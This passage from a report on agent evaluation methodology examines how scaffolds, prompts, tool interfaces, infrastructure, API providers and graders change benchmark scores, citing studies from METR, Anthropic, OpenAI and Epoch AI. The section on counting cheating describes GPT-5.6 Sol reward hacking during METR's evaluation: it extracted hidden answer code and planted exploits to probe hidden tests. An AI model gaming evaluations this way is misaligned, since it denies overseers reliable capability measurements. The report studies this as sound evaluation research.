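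Structured calls did not help everywhere. On the retail tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored far higher with the shared scaffold than GPT-4o, a later and generally stronger model. Zhu and colleagues suggest, from reading the runs, that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. The new interface may therefore have created a parsing problem for one model while removing one for another. Such a surprising ranking is a reason to inspect the interface before drawing conclusions about the models.

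The comparison uses published scores, so the differences also reflect any changes in model version, limits or judging. For example, the shared scaffold allowed 20 steps, and 24.5% of the failure labels that Zhu and colleagues' classifier assigned to DeepSeek-V3.2 were for running out of steps. That limit, rather than the prompt or tools, may explain part of DeepSeek's drop on customer-service tasks.

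A parser can also distort a safety score. On Agent-SafetyBench, which measures the share of interactions that stay safe, Llama-3.1-70B fell from 31.2% in the original scaffold to 21.0% in the shared one, and Qwen2.5-72B fell from 37.3% to 22.9%. Based on the runs, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the shared interface executed more of the agents' actions, including harmful ones that parsing failures had blocked in the original scaffold. If so, those failures had inflated the models' original safety scores.

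### How much work the tools do

A model that has only a shell, as in mini-swe-agent, edits files by writing commands. To fix the median function, it might run a search-and-replace command or a short script. A stray apostrophe can break such a command, and a pattern that matches nothing may leave the file unchanged without any error. A dedicated editing tool typically takes a file name, the old passage and the new one, and returns an error if it cannot find an exact match for the old passage. The tool makes mistakes easier to notice, but the model also has to get its argument format right.

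*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on office, multimedia and dialogue tasks. Its scaffold has a Bash shell, tools for reading, writing and editing files, and seven other built-in tools. A shell can do everything the file tools do, but if a rebuilder kept only Bash, the model would receive different descriptions and error messages and would have to write a different kind of call for each edit.

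Other tools take over decisions that the evaluation is supposed to test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines a benchmark in which agents retrieve data through a deliberately difficult programming interface. The scaffold repeated failed requests, removed duplicate rows, dropped rows of totals, fetched every page of results and submitted the final data. The model made only a few choices, such as which query to run and when to stop fetching pages. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8.

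The near-tie is strong evidence that the published score is a poor measure of the models, but the scaffold may not be the only reason. The benchmark's judge also gave a set of invented records the same score as the correct ones, so the rule-based program may have scored 96.8 without retrieving the right data. Rebuilding this agent with plain request tools would probably produce lower scores and larger differences between models, at least if the judge checked the data.

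It is harder to tell whether specialised scaffolds inflated the scores that fell in the UniACE comparison. Llama-3.1-70B lost 33.7 points on bargaining when Zhu and colleagues replaced the benchmark's own prompts, call formats and coordination between agents with general ones. The original scaffold may have done part of the task for the model, or the general one may have lacked instructions that any sensible user would supply. The two scores alone are consistent with both explanations.

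### What a rejected call costs

Models still make formatting mistakes with structured tools. Across the 14 models in Claw-Eval, the tool schemas rejected 3.3% of calls. Ye and colleagues list the six lowest rates, which run from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 2.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. If every model made the same number of calls, the other eight averaged about 4.7%.

A rebuilt loop could turn this small error rate into a large loss. Suppose it ended the run at the first rejected call, and suppose rejections were independent of each other:

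```
P(run survives n calls) = (1 − r)^n

r = 0.033, n = 40:   0.967^40 ≈ 0.26
```

If the loop ends a run at the first rejected tool call, and each call independently has about a 3.3% chance of rejection, only about 26% of 40-call runs would finish. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Real rejections are probably not independent, because a model that misunderstands an argument format is likely to repeat the mistake in the same run. The errors would then fall in fewer runs, and more than 26% would finish. If the loop instead returned an error and let the model try again, a 40-call run would include about 1.3 rejected calls on average, which matters little unless the budget is tight.

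The same rule could also change the ranking of models. Under the same assumptions, 64% of runs would survive at Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate, 43% at Claude Opus 4.6's, and about 15% at a rejection rate of 4.7%. Comparing models in such a loop would mostly measure how well each model fits the loop's argument formats.

Ye and colleagues cite the rejection rates as evidence that their scaffold, which they partly modelled on Claude Code, does not favour Anthropic's models. Three models from other companies had lower rates than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and four had lower rates than Opus 4.6. This supports the claim only for argument formats, because a prompt or a choice of tools could still suit one family of models better without causing rejections.

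A model's error rate in one interface is a poor predictor of its errors in another. DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the lowest rejection rates in Claw-Eval, at 1.5% of its calls. In UniACE, parsing failures were its most common type of failure, making up 37.8% of the reasons assigned to its failed runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a few bad calls could cause many failures. But they suggest that an evaluator should count rejected calls again after rebuilding the interface, even if the model had few in another one.

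METR's 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview is an early example of a score that depended on fitting the scaffold to the model. o1-preview did poorly in METR's default scaffold but matched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an adapted one, so the first result understated what it could do as an agent. A faithful rebuild of the default scaffold would have reproduced the low score and appeared to confirm it. The second result doesn't show that the two models were equally capable, because similar work on a scaffold for Claude might have raised its score too. For this reason, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* recommends a fixed or equivalent scaffold for comparing models, and treats results from separately optimised scaffolds as a comparison of whole agents. A later section discusses which approach suits a test for dangerous capabilities.

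### The joint exercise on prompts and tools

Government evaluators have directly tested how much changing the prompt or tools matters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies, has run three joint testing exercises. The third included a cybersecurity strand led by the UK's AISI. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests, while Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse them.

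The teams tested two openly released models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode has 79 tasks that proved much easier. In the baseline, each agent had ten attempts per task, a budget of 2.5 million tokens, a shell tool and a Python tool. The baseline temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, was 0.7. The teams then varied the temperature, token budget, prompt and tools one at a time. They compared all prompt versions at a temperature of 1.0.

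They first tried several prompts on Model E and chose two for the full comparison. One added instructions to reason through the problem, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Baseline prompt | Added reasoning instructions | Step-by-step with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E, InterCode | 67.5 | 62.0 | 62.8 |
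| Model F, InterCode | 56.5 | 55.6 | 50.8 |
| Model E, Cybench | 10.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Model F, Cybench | 8.2 | not given | 7.7 |

Neither prompt improved any of these averages. The teams also fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each setting across the whole exercise, allowing for differences in task difficulty, and found no significant effect of the prompt. The drops of more than five points on InterCode are harder to dismiss than this result suggests. With 790 attempts per prompt, the standard error of a difference is roughly 2.5 points, so the two largest drops are slightly more than two standard errors. However, they are the largest of seven comparisons, and the more comparisons there are, the more likely it is that some will show large differences by chance. A rebuilder can conclude that any effect of rewording the prompt on these two models was small, but not that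 there was none.

The report's appendix on prompt variations describes the agents' behaviour using word clouds and quotations from the runs. When Model E failed, it tended to keep using the language of the task ("submit", "analyse", "step"), whereas Model F more often announced that it was giving up. The appendix says that adding reasoning instructions made both models follow the task more closely, especially Model E. This fits the figures in the main text, where all of Model E's failed Cybench runs with those instructions counted as following the task, compared with 50–70% under the other prompts. Yet Model E also had its lowest Cybench score with this prompt. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs with the baseline prompt and in 30–33% with the reasoning instructions, again without solving more tasks. A rebuilder who checks a new prompt by reading a few runs could easily mistake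 more orderly behaviour for better performance.

Some of the quoted runs suggest a problem with the tool interface rather than the prompt. In one, Model F gives up because it has "repeatedly failed to generate a valid tool call". In another, an agent repeatedly says that the system does not respond to tool calls, and each time it writes out a call to the tool for giving up. The call may have appeared as ordinary text that the scaffold never executed. Seah and colleagues also report that Model F called a nonexistent tool at least once in 33% of its runs, compared with 2% for Model E. Most of Model F's calls to nonexistent tools used the name "unknown". This looks more like a placeholder that software inserts when it cannot read a name than something the model invented, so some of the 33% may reflect parsing errors.

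The teams also removed either the shell tools or the Python tool, but the prompt still listed the removed tool. Agents sometimes tried to call it but soon found substitutes, such as running Python from the shell or shell commands from a Python script. Without the shell tools, Model E used the text editor about seven times as often. Success rates fell, most clearly for Model E without a shell, although the statistical model found no significant effect of removing a single tool. Token use rose sharply, but the published increases for InterCode without Python (13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F) are probably unreliable. The Model F figure implies a baseline total of about 3 million tokens for all 790 attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 4% of runs that reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens per run.

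Doubling the token budget to 5 million made almost no difference, but temperature mattered for one model. On InterCode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F's changed little. The summary of findings and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* web page say that Model F was the sensitive one, but the detailed results consistently show that it was Model E, so the summaries have probably swapped the labels. The models also differed in other sampling settings. Model F sampled only from its 64 most likely next tokens, and this restriction, which Model E did not have, may have reduced the effect of high temperature.

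These results come from two models and small changes to a single scaffold. All the prompts used the same call format, so the exercise doesn't contradict the much larger shifts in UniACE, where the format changed. The exercise also turned up an error in InterCode's task 79, whose prompt refers to encrypt.txt although the file in the sandbox is encrypt.py. Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this mistake. A rebuilder who corrects the name without mentioning it would probably get a higher score on that task with the same agent.

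## Task environment, model access and scoring

A team that rebuilds an agent loop means to replace only the scaffold, *H*. But the new loop usually runs on the team's own machines, reaches the model through the team's own account, and passes its results to a grader that the team has installed or rewritten. The environment *E*, the model access *a* and the scoring rule *g* can therefore change along with *H*. If a prime marks each new version, and the model, tasks and token budget stay constant, the gap between the two scores splits into four parts:

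```
gap = S(H', E', a', g') − S(H, E, a, g)

    = [S(H', E', a', g') − S(H, E', a', g')]     scaffold
    + [S(H,  E', a', g') − S(H, E,  a', g')]     environment
    + [S(H,  E,  a', g') − S(H, E,  a,  g')]     model access
    + [S(H,  E,  a,  g') − S(H, E,  a,  g )]     scoring
```

Only the first part measures the scaffold. Computing it requires running the original scaffold in the new environment, but teams often rebuild the loop because they can't run the original. The split also depends on the order of the changes, because limited memory lowers scores more for a scaffold that encourages memory-intensive programs. A team can still vary the environment, access and scoring under its own scaffold. Several organisations have published such comparisons, and some of the effects are as large as those of the loop and the prompts.

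### Memory, processors and time

Anthropic looked into the environment because its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the containers where the agent's commands run, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

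Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task, but container software takes two numbers, the amount it reserves and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended amount for both, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's sandbox provider also followed the published specification, but it allowed containers to exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

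Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap. The table shows the three settings with the main reported results. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the setting had no effect.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
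|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% (p < 0.001) | about 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the limit prevented most crashes but hardly raised the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points, so more than half of that gain must have come from runs that would not have crashed. With more memory, agents could install large packages or run demanding test suites. On a task that involves fitting a Bayesian network, some models start by installing the standard Python data-science packages and run out of memory before they write any solution code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A memory limit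 can therefore favour one model over another, so a new environment could change models' rankings as well as their scores.

The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, though its size varied. Anthropic has not tested other companies' models rigorously. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory, based on 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic reports no significance level for that difference.

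The Terminal-Bench experiment doesn't separate the effects of memory and processors, and it didn't vary time limits. Anthropic says only that time limits matter in some configurations. Its staff have noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they haven't measured this. The 5–10% gain in the previous sections from removing the memory and time limits together is about the same size as Anthropic's 6 points, so memory could account for much of that gain.

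Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the configurations match. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since used Anthropic's method to set its resources, and it gives every task a flat limit of eight hours. The update removed eight tasks and fixed 19, so a report needs to give the benchmark's version to identify the test. Under the new version numbering, a change in the first number means that evaluators must rerun the agents, a change in the second means that they can regrade old runs, and a change in the third means that old results still stand.

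Sometimes part of an environment doesn't work. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that infrastructure difficulties led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. Counting the other 23 as failures would lower a score by up to 4.6 points.

### One model, several providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host the model and sell access to it. To test whether these services are interchangeable, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, changing only the provider and averaging four runs. It also ran GLM-4.6, one of these models, on the retail tasks in τ-bench. Scores depended on the provider for every model, and the problems were noticeably worse for the recent GLM-4.6 than for the established Qwen3.

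Some providers returned empty or truncated replies that had not reached the length limit. Others enforced a lower limit than they advertised, whatever the request specified. gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, so Epoch AI had to drop the providers that allowed less. Amazon Bedrock, reached through the intermediary OpenRouter, did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Providers also returned rate-limit errors when they received too many requests.

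Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times before scoring it as a wrong answer. It doesn't normally handle failures this way for its published scores, so a careful evaluator would see smaller differences. But failures affect agent evaluations more, because each run needs many replies. A truncated reply may lack its tool call, and a loop with Codex's stopping rule would then end the run.

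### What the interface carries from step to step

A model's results can also differ between its developer's own programming interfaces. Epoch AI cites a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when evaluators use OpenAI's Responses API instead of the older Chat Completions. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports the 3% from internal tests with the same prompt and setup, but doesn't specify whether it means percentage points.

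Epoch AI also cites a 23-point difference on τ-bench for the interface of the Chinese developer MiniMax. The original figures in MiniMax (2025) come from a narrower comparison on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. MiniMax's M2 model generates reasoning between tool calls, and the scaffold can either send this reasoning back to the model at the next step or omit it. Chat Completions has no standard way to send it back.

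| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning discarded |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 |

The 23 points therefore measure the effect of losing the reasoning rather than the effect of the interface itself. According to MiniMax, many applications that use Anthropic's interface, which can carry the reasoning, also fail to pass it back. MiniMax's later technical report confirms the direction of the effect. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* lists software engineering among the tasks where the effect was largest, but SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, had the smallest gain in the 2025 figures, so the size of the loss is hard to predict for a new benchmark.

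OpenAI has published a similar result for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out. The official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that scaffold. It scored 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens, when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, and the published scores don't separate the effects of the two changes. The benchmark's makers deliberately chose a plain scaffold to make comparisons fair and expose models' weaknesses, so the lower score measures the model without aids that OpenAI's own products supply.

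Newer interfaces can make an old setup impossible to repeat. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, tool calls work only through the Responses API, and evaluators can no longer set the temperature, which the joint testing exercise varied. The interface also drops the model's reasoning if the scaffold edits earlier parts of the conversation. A scaffold that trims old tool results to save space could therefore lose the reasoning too, even if the same code kept it with an earlier model.

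The interface can affect behaviour as well as ability. In *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior*, AI safety researchers describe a model they fine-tuned (trained further) to write ungrammatically. It made grammatical errors in almost 90% of its answers through Chat Completions but only 10% through the Responses API. They suspect that the two interfaces mark up the prompt differently, though only OpenAI could confirm this. Their other fine-tuned models differed much less between interfaces, but a test for harmful behaviour could still miss it if run through the wrong one.

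### Refusals, server faults and retired models

Some developers run safety classifiers that can stop a request before the model answers. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the Inspect documentation, explains how this affects evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 5 models. A refusal arrives as a normal reply with a special stop reason. Unless the evaluator has changed the settings, the task usually scores zero, and the score alone doesn't distinguish a refusal from a real failure. The evaluator can instead have another Claude model answer, but only through Anthropic's own interface. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services, Inspect ignores this setting and issues a warning.

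How evaluators treat refusals can matter more than any scaffold setting. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% because refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. The model refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. Many dangerous-capability tests cover these subjects, so an outside team using the public interface could record a very low score for a model that did well when its developer tested it without classifiers.

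A model's behaviour can also change under the same name because of faults on the provider's servers, as well as the silent redirects mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes poor responses from Claude in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. One misrouted 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the worst hour, on 31 August (InfoQ, 2025). Another corrupted some of that model's output from 25 August to 2 September. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline. The company says this was partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). An average score may therefore hide a fault that is visible in individual trajectories.

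Developers eventually remove models from their public interfaces. OpenAI lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3, and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, two months after the notice and 14 months after the date in the model's identifier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had exactly a year from the date in its identifier. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparisons, and has promised to preserve the weights. Until a developer restores access, outsiders can only re-examine saved runs. Models with published weights avoid this problem, but evaluators must either handle differences between providers or host the model themselves.

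### Test suites, text matching and judges

The tests that decide the score on most coding benchmarks can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then checked these further, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were found to be broken. Reviews by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

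One task's instructions specify a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Repairing the test or dropping the task would raise that agent's score. Other tests accept incomplete solutions, so repairing them would lower scores. The best models pass 80.3% of all tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or leaked solutions (covered in a later section).

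For questions with short answers, the grader usually searches the output for a pattern. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found a different prompt in each. One requires a last line of the form "Answer: C", and another requires only the letter. If a team copies the first library's search pattern but writes its own prompt, the grader may reject a correct "(C)". Epoch AI's trials with different prompts and temperatures gave averages between 74% and 80% for one model. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

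Other benchmarks use a second language model, which grades the answers in SimpleQA and plays the customer in τ-bench. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect. In its τ-bench trial, GLM-4.6 played both agent and customer through the same provider, so a faulty connection could spoil either side of the conversation. Grader errors also affect safety results. In one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), OpenAI found that Claude models matched its o3 only after it accounted for the automatic grader's errors.

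### How to count cheating

An agent can also pass a task by cheating, and evaluators must decide how to count those runs. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, June 2026), this decision changed the model's estimated time horizon by a factor of more than 20. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold.

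| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest estimate is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model for finding a flaw in the test. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical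 threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities.

Reproducing METR's estimate would take more than copying its counting rule. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact task wording influence how often a model cheats, so a new scaffold could change the number of attempts. Closing a loophole in the environment would remove the opportunity to exploit it. METR also had access to the model's raw reasoning, and a team without it would probably miss more attempts and count them as honest successes.

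### Traces in the trajectories

Trajectories often contain clues to the cause of a gap in scores, if both teams save them in full. These clues justify investigation but don't prove the cause, since an agent may repeat a command because it is confused or because the scaffold deleted the first result. Changes to the grader don't affect the agent's steps, so teams can detect them by scoring the same saved runs with both graders. The table includes the scaffold details from the previous two sections.

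| Component | Change a rebuilder may make unawares | Trace in the trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop | Ends the run at any reply without a tool call | Runs stop after a progress comment |
| Context handling | Deletes or summarises old steps sooner | Agent repeats earlier commands or failed ideas |
| Tool interface | Uses a new call format or vaguer error messages | Rejected calls, or calls left as ordinary text |
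| Memory limit | Kills the container at the recommended amount | Out-of-memory errors, often while installing packages |
| Time limit | Allows less time, or uses slower machines | Runs end in the middle of a command |
| Provider | Imposes a lower output limit or ignores a setting | Truncated replies, or equally long reasoning at every effort level |
| Programming interface | Discards reasoning between steps | Agent works out the same plan again at each step |
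| Safety classifiers | Block requests or pass them to another model | Refusal stop reasons, or a second model's name in the log |
| Model version | Uses a redirected name or a faulty server | Often none, apart from the run date and version identifier |
| Tests or text matching | Repairs a test or uses a stricter pattern | None in the agent's steps; the same final work gets a different score |
| Model judge | Uses a different grading model | None in the agent's steps; the judge's verdicts differ |
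| Simulated user | Uses a different model as the customer | Different replies to similar questions from the agent |
| Cheating rule | Counts, fails or discards cheating runs | Exploits in runs marked as successes, or runs missing from the total |

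## How far scores move when the scaffold is exchanged

A team has to run both scaffolds with the same model, tasks and grader to measure how much of a gap between two scores comes from the scaffold. Several groups have done this with scaffolds from different makers, and their results indicate roughly how large an error a careless rebuild could introduce. A careful rebuild should cause a smaller error, because its author tries to imitate the original loop, while these experiments deliberately compare different scaffolds.

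### One model, two scaffolds

The largest collection of scaffold swaps comes from a public leaderboard hosted at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, and all ran in a single evaluation framework. For most benchmarks, the researchers used a scaffold written specifically for that benchmark. They also built a generalist scaffold with the same tools and prompts for every benchmark. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues explain in a reanalysis of the data that the model acts in this generalist scaffold by writing Python code.

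Swapping the scaffold changed scores most on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random subset of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The specialised scaffold for this benchmark is SWE-Agent, which gives the model a custom shell interface for editing code. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

| Model (reasoning effort) | SWE-Agent | Generalist scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (low) | 54 | 6 |
| o3 (medium) | 46 | 0 |
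| GPT-4.1 | 44 | 2 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 46 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54 | 42 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 6 |

In SWE-Agent, all the OpenAI and Anthropic models scored between 44% and 54%. In the generalist scaffold, the Claude models scored 24% to 46%, but no OpenAI model scored above 12%. A model that solves 46% of the tasks in one scaffold and none in another has probably failed to fit the second scaffold's format. Someone who had only the generalist scores would instead conclude that OpenAI's models were bad at repairing software.

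Most of these scores come from single runs, because repeating them would have cost too much. With 50 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 points. Chance could therefore explain the 12-point gap for Claude Opus 4.1, but not the 48-point gap for o4-mini.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that generalist scaffolds are much less accurate than specialised ones. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. But on GAIA, the generalist scaffold scored higher in six of nine comparisons with Open Deep Research, a specialised scaffold for web research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning effort scored 64.2% on GAIA with the generalist scaffold and 35.8% with Open Deep Research. Kapoor and colleagues left the GAIA results out of their conclusion because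 the set of runs was incomplete.

The project's researchers also found that the official scaffold for the airline tasks in τ-bench includes worked examples in its prompt, some of them from the test set. They noticed this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, when an automated search of the trajectories flagged it. Rerunning the official code would have reproduced the inflated scores. A rebuild with fresh examples would probably have produced lower scores, which would have been more accurate.

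### Coding and biology benchmarks

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on the full SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are maximum gaps, which tend to grow as more scaffolds are compared. Epoch AI calls the scaffold the biggest single influence on overall performance, although it later says this of the model provider in the same article.

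Claude Opus 4.5 shows a similar effect on SWE-Bench Pro. According to leaderboard figures that Zhang and colleagues cite, it scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point range among six leading models in SEAL. The range was narrow partly because all six models were among the best available, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the scaffold's importance.

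OpenAI has since found many faulty tasks in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, so the figures above are evidence of scaffold effects, not of what current models can do. The faults may also have distorted those effects. If no scaffold can pass a broken task honestly, such tasks shrink the measured difference between scaffolds.

Differences were larger in *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on 146 problems in spatial biology. This specialised field studies where in a tissue each gene is active. Each problem supplies real experimental data from just before one step of an analysis, and a fixed rule grades the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 attempted every problem three times in each of three scaffolds.

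| Scaffold | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain base scaffold | 38.4% | 31.3–45.4% |
| Claude Code | 48.1% | 40.9–55.3% |
| Latch | 61.7% | 55.3–68.1% |

The difference between the best and worst scaffolds is 23.3 points. Workman and colleagues suggest that the better scaffolds mainly help on tasks that need many steps and intermediate programming. The base agent's results fit this explanation. It averaged fewer than three steps per problem, and its pass rate rose from 26% in one-step runs to 50% in runs of six or more steps. However, the largest gain from the base scaffold to Latch, 34 points, came on quality-control tasks, which they don't give as an example of such tasks. Built-in knowledge of the field may have helped more than extra steps on quality control.

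The researchers all work at LatchBio, which developed the winning scaffold, and they tested that scaffold with only one model. LatchBio probably wrote it with problems of this kind in mind. This objection applies less to the gain from the base scaffold to Claude Code, because Claude Code comes from another company and doesn't specialise in biology.

### Effects that depend on the model

The leaderboard data show that changing the scaffold does not affect all models equally, so a rebuilder cannot measure the difference once and correct for it. The table gives two models' scores, in percent, with two scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. SeeAct works from screenshots, and Browser-Use controls the browser through automation software.

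| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 32.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 | 38.3 | 33.3 |
| Average | 35.3 | 35.2 | 35.2 |

The two scaffolds have nearly the same average, yet moving from SeeAct to Browser-Use costs GPT-5 about 10 points and gains Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 10. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of the scaffold depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues split the variance of scores into three parts, which come out as follows for these four scores:

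```
Var(score) = Var(each model's average over scaffolds)
           + Var(each scaffold's average over models)
           + interaction

      29.5 = 3.7 + 0.0 + 25.8
```

In this example, the interaction makes up 87% of the variance. The pair is extreme, but most other models follow the same pattern. Kapoor and colleagues report that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models in SeeAct, but GPT-4.1 was an exception in their results, scoring 36.3% in Browser-Use and 30.3% in SeeAct. Among the ten model settings they tried in both scaffolds, GPT-5 ranked first in SeeAct and sixth in Browser-Use.

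An outside team might check its rebuilt scaffold by matching a published score for an older model, then use the scaffold to evaluate a new one. This check is unreliable because the effect of changing scaffolds depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% in SeeAct and 40.0% in Browser-Use, close enough to pass for a match, but a team that relied on this match would have underestimated GPT-5 by ten percentage points.

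Some scaffolds help every model tested. Gundlach and colleagues contrast GAIA, where changing scaffolds helped some models and hurt others, with ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code beat the generalist scaffold for all seven model settings tried in both. For example, o3 scored 33.3% with the self-debugging scaffold and 9.8% with the generalist one.

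The same reanalysis found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after controlling for cost and benchmark. This result depends heavily on the generalist scaffold, which was the baseline for most comparisons. A baseline that worked better with OpenAI's models would probably have reduced the share of variation explained by scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results are relative to this baseline.

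A scaffold can also hide differences between models by doing the work itself. An earlier section described a data-retrieval benchmark on which a program with no language model nearly tied with Claude and Kimi. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, researchers left decisions about retries, duplicates and page fetching to the models, and graded the submitted records against the true ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable then scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. In a paired test with seven models, neither the new scaffold nor the new grader was enough on its own to separate them. The researchers also ran the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Switching between them shifted the same model's average reward by up to 0.267 and changed the models' ranking.

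### Whether two scaffolds rank models alike

A single number can summarise how well a benchmark's ranking survives a change of scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, call it inter-scaffold reliability. It works like agreement between two examiners who mark the same candidates, with scaffolds as the examiners and models as the candidates. For two scaffolds drawn at random and run on the same *n* tasks, the definition is:

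```
                 V_model + V_model×task / n
R = ----------------------------------------------------------
    V_model + V_model×task / n + V_model×scaffold + V_rest / n

V_model            lasting differences between models
V_model×task       some models suit some tasks
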